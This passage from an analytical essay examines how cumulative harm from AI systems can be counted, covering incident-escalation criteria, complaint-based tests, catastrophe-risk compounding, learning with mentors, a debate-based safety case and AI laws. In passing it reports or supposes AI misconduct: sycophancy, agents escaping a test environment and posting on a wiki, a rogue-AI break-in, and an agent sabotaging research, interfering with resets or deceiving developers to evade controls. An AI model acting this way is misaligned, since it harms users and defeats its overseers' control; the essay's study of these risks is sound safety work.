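Incident databases can also miss gradual harm, because each piece may be too minor to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether rules for flagging serious incidents would catch such harm. They drew up eight criteria from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, and arranged them as a flowchart. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is and whether the damage can be undone.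 They then took ten incidents through the flowchart and varied the facts to see when the result would change. Five incidents qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. They worked less well for Grok's sexualised images, which appeared at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, and an incident normally needs a 4 to qualify. The images qualified only because the flowchart lets assessors treat incidents with the same root cause as one. EU banks must already group their computer failures this way, but Gomez and colleagues found no comparable rule in the main AI laws.

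The severity scale also has no good description for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, the main harms from manipulation and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Grok images and a group of cases of psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine levels across categories. The flowchart still put both in the most serious group, so the assessors apparently relied on judgement that isn't in the written scale. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have decided differently.

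Spotting such patterns requires data from several companies, but their published figures aren't comparable. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means that the AI could undermine the person's own judgement. OpenAI counted people while Anthropic counted conversations, and they studied different problems.

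Even on its own, OpenAI's weekly figure can't be added up into a yearly total, because some people will be counted in more than one week. Half a million people a week could mean anywhere from 500,000 people a year, if the same users are at risk all year, to 26 million, if they are different every week. The weekly figure also includes people who were already ill and whom ChatGPT may have helped.

For steady harms like these, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a tolerance. AI companies would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before setting tolerances. This should be good at catching a bad update. But a chatbot that harmed the same number of people every week would never set off the alarm, however large the total became. A regulator who cares about cumulative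 harm has to look at the level of harm as well as changes in it.

### Testing complaints against a baseline

Vaccine regulators also work with incomplete and unreliable reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the regulators' approach to AI. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. Whoever runs the scheme would decide in advance which patterns call for action and analyse the reports together. Dai and colleagues think the existing databases can show little more than how often certain kinds of news occur, because they mix news stories about many systems.

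Dai and colleagues model their approach mainly on VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. One case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have become ill anyway, so investigators check whether a problem is reported more often than a baseline would predict. After the Covid-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think someone could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

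In earlier work, Dai and others developed a test of this kind that runs continuously as reports arrive. A simple form of it could compare two versions of a chatbot. If the new version handles 10% of conversations and is no worse than the old one, it should get about 10% of complaints. To check whether it gets 20% instead, the test starts a score at 1. It multiplies the score by 2 (0.2/0.1) for every complaint about the new version and by about 0.89 (0.8/0.9) for every complaint about the old one. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

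If the new version is no worse than the old one, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the new version's true share of complaints is 20%, meaning its harm rate is 2.25 times the old one's, the alarm will typically come after about 70 complaints.

This test works even if people report only one harm in a thousand, as long as they report harms from both versions equally often. That is a much weaker condition than full reporting, but it may not hold. For example, users may complain more about an update after newspapers criticise it. The company also has to disclose that the new version handles 10% of conversations. The result is a ratio between the two versions, so it doesn't show the total harm from either.

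Social media already serves, unintentionally, as a partial incident database. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update quickly partly because thousands of people on Twitter (now X) were sharing funny or shocking examples of it. At about the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives with severe delusions that seemed to involve ChatGPT, but those accounts didn't lead to a similarly quick response. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues speculate that the pattern was also less obvious because the reports were long personal stories. A formal database would at least give harms a chance of being noticed when the reports aren't entertaining.

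A reporting system would have its own weaknesses, which Dai and colleagues discuss at length. Some people will submit false reports, and many others won't know the system exists. A company that runs its own system can ignore the results or keep them secret, while an outside group can't fix the product and may run out of money.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate unreported cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one database has 200 AI frauds from one year, another has 500, and 100 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, there were 1,000 in total.

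This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so a widely reported case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. Comparing a news database with police or hospital records would work better, if those records include whether AI was involved.

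A random sample avoids the reporting problem. Suppose a company has independent reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, and they find 8 harmful replies. If the service handled a billion conversations that year, the best estimate is 800,000 harmful replies, with a 95% range of roughly 350,000 to 1.6 million. This is an imprecise estimate of the total, but counting news stories can't provide one at all. With enough conversations, reviewers who knew which version wrote each reply could also estimate each version's total.

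Only the companies have data on how much their systems are used. Waymo publishes its mileage, and a chatbot developer could likewise publish the number of conversations each version handles every month. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies currently publish occasional snapshots. Legal duties to report serious incidents would add more cases, but not the usage data. A harmful reply also doesn't necessarily injure anyone, and finding out what happened to people afterwards would require following some of them, with their consent.

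### Harm without an incident

Some harm may never appear in these counts because no single reply is harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the person likes, and the person finds it harder to consider other ways of seeing the situation. If the person ends up isolated, nobody can report a specific bad answer or say when the harm occurred.

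According to Li and colleagues, safety work underestimates harms like this because it concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this *trajectory neglect* and give several reasons for it. Unlike a dangerous answer, a slow loss of confidence leaves nothing to copy and inspect. The cause is also hard to find, since a chatbot may make people lonely and lonely people may turn to chatbots. And an average can hide a small group who are badly affected.

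If harm can build up over many conversations with the same person, the formula for cumulative harm needs a different measure of exposure. Suppose one chatbot has 10 conversations with each of 100,000 people, and another has 1,000 conversations with each of 1,000 people. Each handles a million conversations. If harm develops only after several hundred conversations with one person, the first chatbot harms nobody and the second could harm up to 1,000 people. Reviewers who checked random conversations might find nothing wrong with either. Measuring this kind of harm requires counting people and following them over time.

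Li and colleagues present their argument as a hypothesis to test. They say the comparison with social media suggests what to look for but doesn't show that repeated use of AI is harmful. Their evidence from social media is mixed. People who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later, but a study of teenagers found that social media use was associated with better moods in some, worse moods in others and little change in the rest.

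The direct evidence on chatbots is also limited. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI changed how people sought advice and made them less satisfied with real social contact. A four-week trial assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant difference in the measured outcomes between the groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already. Another study found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. The effect of months or years of use is largely unknown.

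Li and colleagues recommend measuring how people are doing at the start and again over time. Some checks should come well after a chat ends, to distinguish brief relief from lasting change. Developers can also run simulated users through long series of conversations, with the chatbot's memory switched on and off, to see whether it corrects a one-sided account or keeps reinforcing it. These simulations show how the chatbot behaves, but they can't measure its effects on people, such as loneliness. Reporting forms should let people describe a pattern over several weeks without having to identify one offending sentence.

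All of this involves collecting some very private conversations. Li and colleagues warn that this collection could become an excuse for surveillance, and want researchers to obtain consent, collect as little as possible and delete the data promptly. They would also adjust the amount of evidence to the product, requiring far more for a persistent personal adviser than for a single-task tool.

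## When one event outweighs the sum

Slow harms are hard to detect, but researchers can add the ones they find to the total. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but it adds nothing to the total until it happens.

Adding up harms works best when they are small, frequent and recoverable. Suppose experts expect a product to cause 1,100 unrelated injuries a year. If they are right, the actual number will almost always be within about 6% of that, so a year with 550 injuries would be strong evidence that the product is safer than they thought. If the number is higher than expected, the developer can fix the product, and the bad year becomes a small part of the long-run total.

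The risk of one rare accident can outweigh all the other harms in the total. Suppose each new version from the invented developers A and B also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that harms 10 million people. That adds 10,000 expected harms per version. A released four versions, so its expected harms for the year rise from 2,800 to about 42,800. B released one, so its expected harms rise from 1,200 to about 11,200. But A has a 99.6% chance of getting through the year without such an accident, and anyone adding up its harms would then still get 2,800.

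### Heavy tails

Real accidents come in many sizes. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large events are rare, but not rare enough to ignore, so a handful of them can account for much of the total. A simple invented example gives the chance that an incident injures more than $x$ people as

$$P(X > x) = x^{-1.1} \quad \text{for } x \geq 1$$

More than half of these incidents injure fewer than two people, but the average is 11 injuries. Half of the expected harm comes from incidents with more than 1,000 injuries, and only about one incident in 2,000 is that large.

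A developer with 100 such incidents should expect 1,100 injuries in total. But about 95% of such developers won't have had an incident with more than 1,000 injuries, and their totals will average only about 550. When injuries were unrelated, a total of 550 was strong evidence of a safer product, but here it is roughly what a developer with an average product would have if it hadn't yet had a very large incident.

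More careful statistics don't help much. Estimating the exponent from those 100 incidents gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3. At 1.3, the average incident causes 4.3 injuries. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, and the expected total is limited only by the number of people who could be injured.

### Thirty releases that each pass the test

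If a catastrophe would end everything, it can happen only once, so what matters is the chance that it ever happens. When version $v$ has a chance $p_v$ of causing one, independently of the others, that chance is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{v=1}^{n} (1 - p_v)$$

If each release has a 1% risk, the combined risk is 9.6% for ten releases and 26% for thirty. A regulator that approves any release with a risk of at most 1% would approve all thirty. To keep their combined risk at 1%, it would have to limit each one's risk to about 1 in 3,000.

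The figures change if the risks are correlated. Suppose some of the danger comes from a possible flaw in the training method, which every version would inherit and which would cause a catastrophe at the first release.

| Releases | Independent risks | Half the risk from a shared flaw | All the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 14.5% | 1% |

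In the last column, surviving the first release rules out the flaw, so later releases add no risk. In the independent column, the risk from each release doesn't depend on how earlier ones went. Real releases presumably fall somewhere in between, since developers reuse old methods but also add new abilities.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's risk as the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The formula for combined risk is then exact even if releases are not independent, and correlation between them appears as a risk that falls after each release without a catastrophe. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each release, the combined risk stays below 2% however many releases there are. Compounding therefore makes catastrophe nearly certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough.

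It is very hard to check whether the risk of a catastrophe per release is falling. If the risk is equal and independent across releases, thirty releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 9.5% per release. Showing that the risk is at most 1% would take about 300 such releases.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Regret theory has the same problem. If each mistake adds 1 to the regret, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ allows about 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds. This is excellent for choosing advertisements but inadequate when one mistake is fatal.

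The algorithms also need to try each option. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why that fails when the world contains a *trap*, a state that causes a permanent loss once entered. For example, an agent might have two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 each round and one that leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so no algorithm can guarantee avoiding the trap in both.

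Most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state, so they ignore the loss from a fatal first move, as in Arora and colleagues' example. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet this standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

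### Asking for help

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand a decision to an advisor, such as a human operator. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, one of which must be true. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If so, the action might lead to a trap, and the advisor acts instead. The agent keeps updating how likely it considers each hypothesis and drops those that become too unlikely.

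The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have some small chance of taking the best long-run action in every situation. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task, and the agent can learn to do better than the advisor. Kosoy proves that with a planning horizon of $T$ steps, regret grows at most like $T^{3/4}$ and the number of requests for help at most like $T^{1/4}$. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the agent would lose about 3% of the reward and ask for help about 32 times.

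The constants are large, though. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by a hundred multiplies the bound on regret by at least a thousand. The agent also has a small chance of dropping the true hypothesis and entering a trap.

Plaut and colleagues study agents that never see exactly the same situation twice. The reward in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these chances. It can ask a mentor what to do, but it never observes the chances, because in real life people see only whether a disaster happened.

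Asking a mentor for help isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, there are cases where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. They divide situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It would make about 450,000 wrong guesses. If these carried an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 1 in 80,000.

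The positive result therefore needs more assumptions. The mentor's policy has to come from a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Advice also has to carry over to similar situations:

$$\left|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $L$ limits how quickly advice from another situation $x'$ becomes unreliable as $x'$ gets farther from $x$. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks for help if the mentor has never recommended its planned action in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

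Under these assumptions, the agent's *total* extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor. The total can fall because the agent knows the number of rounds in advance and is more cautious when there are more of them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn a high reward in a world with traps and no resets. The paper compares separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap, everything the mentor earns afterwards counts against it.

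The algorithm needs a great deal of supervision. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on requests for help over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n = 10$ and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, that is about 530,000 requests, or roughly one every other round. The bound on total extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so getting it down to 1% would take about $10^{44}$ rounds. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do.

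These papers prove that a learner doesn't have to experience a catastrophe to avoid one, which matters for the argument that learning requires use. But instead of learning from the harm, the learner relies on a mentor who already knows what is safe. A doctor could be the mentor for a medical AI, though there may be no such person when a developer is deciding whether to release a system more capable than any before it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

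### Low stakes and high stakes

A regret guarantee is therefore less reassuring when a single decision can do more damage. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished *low-stakes* settings, where a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage and so only average behaviour matters, from *high-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can be disastrous.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Let $\rho$ be the most damage that one decision can do and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, would be of the order of

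$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

The product $\rho k$ is again the exposure window, the harm per decision times the number of decisions before the fix. If $k$ is 100, the bound after a million decisions is $100{,}000\rho$, an average of a tenth of the worst case per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average is a hundredth of the worst case. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, the bound exceeds everything there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing.

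Even if each decision has low stakes, the overall outcome can still be bad. If the training signal rewards the wrong thing, a system can do enormous damage in thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage it. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs relies on debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a human judge, or a simulation of one, picks the winner. The safety case depends on four claims: that the agent has learned to debate well, that debating well requires being mostly honest, that continued training keeps the agent honest in use, and that the setting it works in can tolerate the remaining errors.

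To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the data centre is reset. Nobody uses the paper unless it passes repeated debates. They assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that successful sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows.

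Whether an agent's error rate is acceptable depends on how many bad actions sabotage takes in a given workplace. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session with an error rate of 0.1%, which gives about ten bad actions. If sabotage takes fifty, the developer has a comfortable margin. If it takes only one, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad action is over 99.99%.

Errors could also build up across sessions. Resetting the data centre should prevent that, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. The isolation could also fail, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

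In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third also fails, because an error may be final, so the developer can't rely on correcting the agent afterwards. The agent might behave well in training and badly in use. Buhl and colleagues suggest screening many proposed actions before the agent takes any of them, but say this would only partly solve the problem. They think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes, and they don't think current techniques support a strong argument even for the easier, low-stakes case.

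### The doomed climber

So far, preventing a harm has always counted in a developer's favour. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that preventing AI failures may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to let her fall from higher up.

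Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures. If that is right, a very low total of harm may only mean that a developer's record has more room to get worse.

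The last premise is hard to reject, but each of the others is open to challenge. By the compounding formula, failure is certain only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. Jin and Lee also call catastrophic failures inevitable, but the theorem they cite proves only that such failures are possible. It says that in any world with at least three situations and two time steps, someone could construct a mistaken picture of the world that leads to disaster. Cappelen and Hawthorne themselves, writing with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*, examine four ways humanity might survive. In two of them, something stops AI from becoming extremely powerful.

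Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose a failure of the first release would kill 1,000 people, the damage doubles with each release, and the risk of failure starts at 1%. If the risk halves each time, every release has 10 expected deaths, and the total grows forever. If the risk falls by two thirds each time, the total never exceeds 30. But safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and switches, a problem the philosophers call *bottlenecking*. If this stops the risk from falling below, say, 0.1%, expected deaths per release soon start doubling. They also argue that safety demands a precision that destruction doesn't, and that even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, one lapse could be disastrous.

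This is a good argument against releasing ever more powerful systems indefinitely. It is a weaker one against safety measures, because a developer that can't lower the risk further can stop releasing systems. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, one reader objected that it overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt in development. That is more like telling the climber to come down than giving her chalk. Another reader accepted that the argument applied to his own proposals for controlling AI.

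The second premise treats the first failure as if it determined the whole outcome. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack hits the town and kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. You should obviously save the village, so the right choice here depends on total deaths, not on the size of the first failure.

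They answer that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. If only lives count, this would justify letting the village burn as long as it raised the town's chance of escape by more than about 7 percentage points. So the argument works only if small failures prevent large ones, either by teaching people or by stopping the development of more capable models. The record gives little reason to expect that small failures will stop development. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic model within days and kept releasing new ones, and Grok's sexualised images didn't end image generation.

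Those cases aren't a direct test, because Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The definition also limits what follows from their argument, since preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide doesn't clearly postpone an event of that size. The philosophers say they don't object to ordinary measures to limit damage unless these speed up the development of more powerful systems.

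Measures that soften the fall, such as a net under the climber, challenge the second premise too. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures may make the timing of a failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage when damage accelerates. If damage grows with the square of the number of years, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failing in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but leads to 41 units on average. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they both help the climber up and let her slow her fall.

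The argument still gives reason to be wary of measures that make AI look safe enough to expand without making it safe at higher levels of power. Patching every visible fault could have this effect if investors and regulators took the low total harm as permission to go faster. Hiding small failures would be worse, because nobody would learn from them. The simulations and small trials that Jin and Lee recommend can provide the lessons of small failures without exposing the public to them.

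### No second try

The opposite worry is that the public puts up with early harm for lessons that won't apply to the one system that could cause a catastrophe. In the inequality for early release, the reduction in the later harm rate would then be zero for that system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a case like this. Engineers usually make things safe by studying what went wrong. But researchers can safely practise controlling only systems too weak to defeat them. The same methods must then work on a system strong enough to defeat them, and if they don't, nobody will be left to try again. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, had already contrasted ordinary computer security, which tries to reduce the number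 of successful attacks, with the control of superintelligence, which would have to prevent every one. They thought that impossible, because every security system eventually fails.

If this is right, cumulative harm is useless as a warning. It could stay low for years and then include everyone.

One reply is that developers could practice on earlier AI models even if they get only one try at the decisive system, much as surgeons get one try at each patient but learn on others. That practice could carry over if the decisive system resembles the earlier models closely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that weaker systems differ from the decisive one in the way that matters, because they couldn't win. OpenAI's long-running model is mild evidence for both sides, since the older tests missed its failures but limited internal use revealed them.

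Christiano gives another reply in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview. He expects several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to avoid harm. If one protection fails, another may still work. Compounding favours safety here, because three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of disasters would together let through one in 1,000.

Correlation raises the combined risk when safeguards share a weakness, although it lowers that risk when releases share their risks. If one trick gets past all three safeguards, they let through up to one in ten, no better than a single safeguard. A superintelligent opponent would presumably look for such a trick, so the reply depends on how different the safeguards are.

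*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI start-up Mechanize, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and vague theory, and offers nothing that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the confidence of the book's title. Mechanize has a commercial interest in AI progress, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. Still, when an event can happen only once, the claim that it will happen is hard to test beforehand, and so is the claim that it won't. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the two also predict no catastrophe until AI becomes powerful enough.

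## What a running total can decide, and the rules that use it

Suppose a regulator can license only one of the invented developers, A or B, for a second year. B has the better record, with 1,200 harms in the first year against A's 2,800. But A's latest version is safer, so A would cause 1,600 harms in the second year, compared with B's 3,200. Picking B for its better record would cause 1,600 more harms than picking A, and neither choice would undo the harms from the first year.

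### The sunk-harm objection

Economists call money that nobody can recover a *sunk cost*, and they advise ignoring it when deciding what to do next. Past harm is sunk in the same sense. If a regulator chooses option $a$, the expected total is

$$H(a) = H_{\text{past}} + \mathbb{E}\left[H_{\text{future}}(a)\right]$$

The first term is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one has the lowest total. Today's release decision should depend only on the second term.

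The objection is correct, and it rules out using a developer's past total as the test for its next release. Past harm can still change the forecast of future harm. For example, someone who has had several hundred bad conversations with a chatbot may be easier to hurt than a new user. But a good forecast would already account for that.

People also have to choose policies, settle claims and decide whose forecasts to believe, and a total can help with all of these.

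When a regulator chooses a policy before the first launch, none of the harm has happened yet, so the expected total should include all of it. RAND used its model of driverless cars this way to compare rules for when sales could begin. An end-state score would be wrong for that comparison because it leaves out the 2,400 harms that A caused in its first three quarters.

Claims depend on what actually happened, so they need a recorded total. Compensation and blame can still differ. Compensation should follow the actual harm, because a person injured by a chatbot has lost just as much whether or not the developer was careful. Blame should follow the harm that the developer could have expected at the time. A company that ran a 1% risk of disaster behaved badly even if the disaster never happened and its record shows no harm.

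The sunk-harm objection doesn't rule out fines for past harm. A fine doesn't undo the harm, but developers can anticipate it before they launch. If regulators forgave all past harm because it was past, the threat of a fine would be empty, and the next developer would have less reason to be careful.

Comparing total actual harm with total predicted harm can show that a developer's forecasts are too low, even when no single release does. Suppose a developer predicts 10 serious harms from each of six releases, and the actual numbers are 14, 12, 15, 13, 15 and 14. None of these is very surprising alone, because if the forecast is right and harms are independent, a single release will cause 15 or more about 8% of the time. But the six add up to 83 against a forecast of 60, and a total that high or higher would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Actual harm has been about 38% higher than the developer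 predicted, so a regulator should read its next forecast of 10 as about 14. The past total therefore affects the next release decision, but only as evidence about future harm.

### What the laws count

Most AI laws don't use a total at all. The table compares the main ones with a rule for financial firms.

| Rule | Applies from | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | One serious incident at a time |
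| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | One critical safety incident at a time |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | One safety incident at a time, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| US change plans for medical AI | December 2022 | A series of planned changes to one device |
| DORA, for EU financial firms | January 2025 | One computer failure, or several with the same cause |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The act's accompanying code of practice gives developers 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the type of incident. It also asks them to include any related patterns they notice, such as near misses. But a pattern doesn't trigger a report on its own, so a developer with a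 thousand small harms and no serious incident has no incident report in which to include the pattern.

Some events don't fit any of the categories. In 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the posts were not clearly either.

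SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

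The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that the law has no rule for combining incidents. A fault that seriously injured one person in each of 60 separate events would not reach the threshold, although a single accident that seriously injured 60 people would.

Loss of control counts under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury, which helps explain why the law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that part of the definition, 80 losses of control that injure nobody add up to zero. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the law that works without confirmed harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California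 to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish something like a running count, a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. Because the law requires the figures to be anonymous and aggregated, they may show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which developer has the most. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If California ever allowed a count by developer, it would be useful for others to copy.

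The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher limit depends on a developer's earlier violations of the law, such as failing to report. A company that reports every incident on time does not violate the reporting duty, however many incidents there are.

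The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, shows that a law can add up incidents. It requires EU financial firms to report computer failures that cross certain thresholds, such as affecting more than 100,000 clients, lasting over 24 hours or costing over €100,000. Failures that recur within six months and appear to have the same cause count together. Gomez and colleagues prefer these graduated thresholds to SB 53's, which leave out much moderate harm. An AI law could fairly easily borrow the rule for recurring failures, but it would be hard to decide when two bad conversations have the same cause.

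### Approving the changes in advance

American regulators treat medical AI differently. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what their effects might be. It can then make them without a new application. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from more hospitals, as long as the retrained software passes the agreed tests.

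In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each changed version with the device *without* any of the changes, and to describe the combined effect of all the changes. This guidance is the only AI rule here that covers a whole sequence of versions.

Comparing each version with the original prevents gradual decline. If an update may miss up to 1 percentage point more tumours than the version before it, ten updates could all pass the test and together add 10 points to the miss rate. Requiring every version to stay within 1 point of the original limits the total increase to 1 point.

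The plan is still a forecast about a series of changes rather than a total of harm, and manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries separately. It also requires manufacturers to know roughly what the changes will be. That is reasonable for X-ray software, but a chatbot developer could hardly have listed in 2023 what its models would be doing in 2026.

### How small additions become a large risk

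Some company safety policies allow the kind of gradual decline that the FDA tries to prevent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from 2024 and 2025 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to an existing danger.

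This reasoning makes sense for a single decision. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding another one prevents very little harm.

The problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose attackers would succeed 100 times a year without AI, and every company follows a rule that each release may add at most 5% to the existing risk.

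| Releases | Attacks a year, if each may add 5% to the current level | Attacks a year, if all together may add 5% to the original level |
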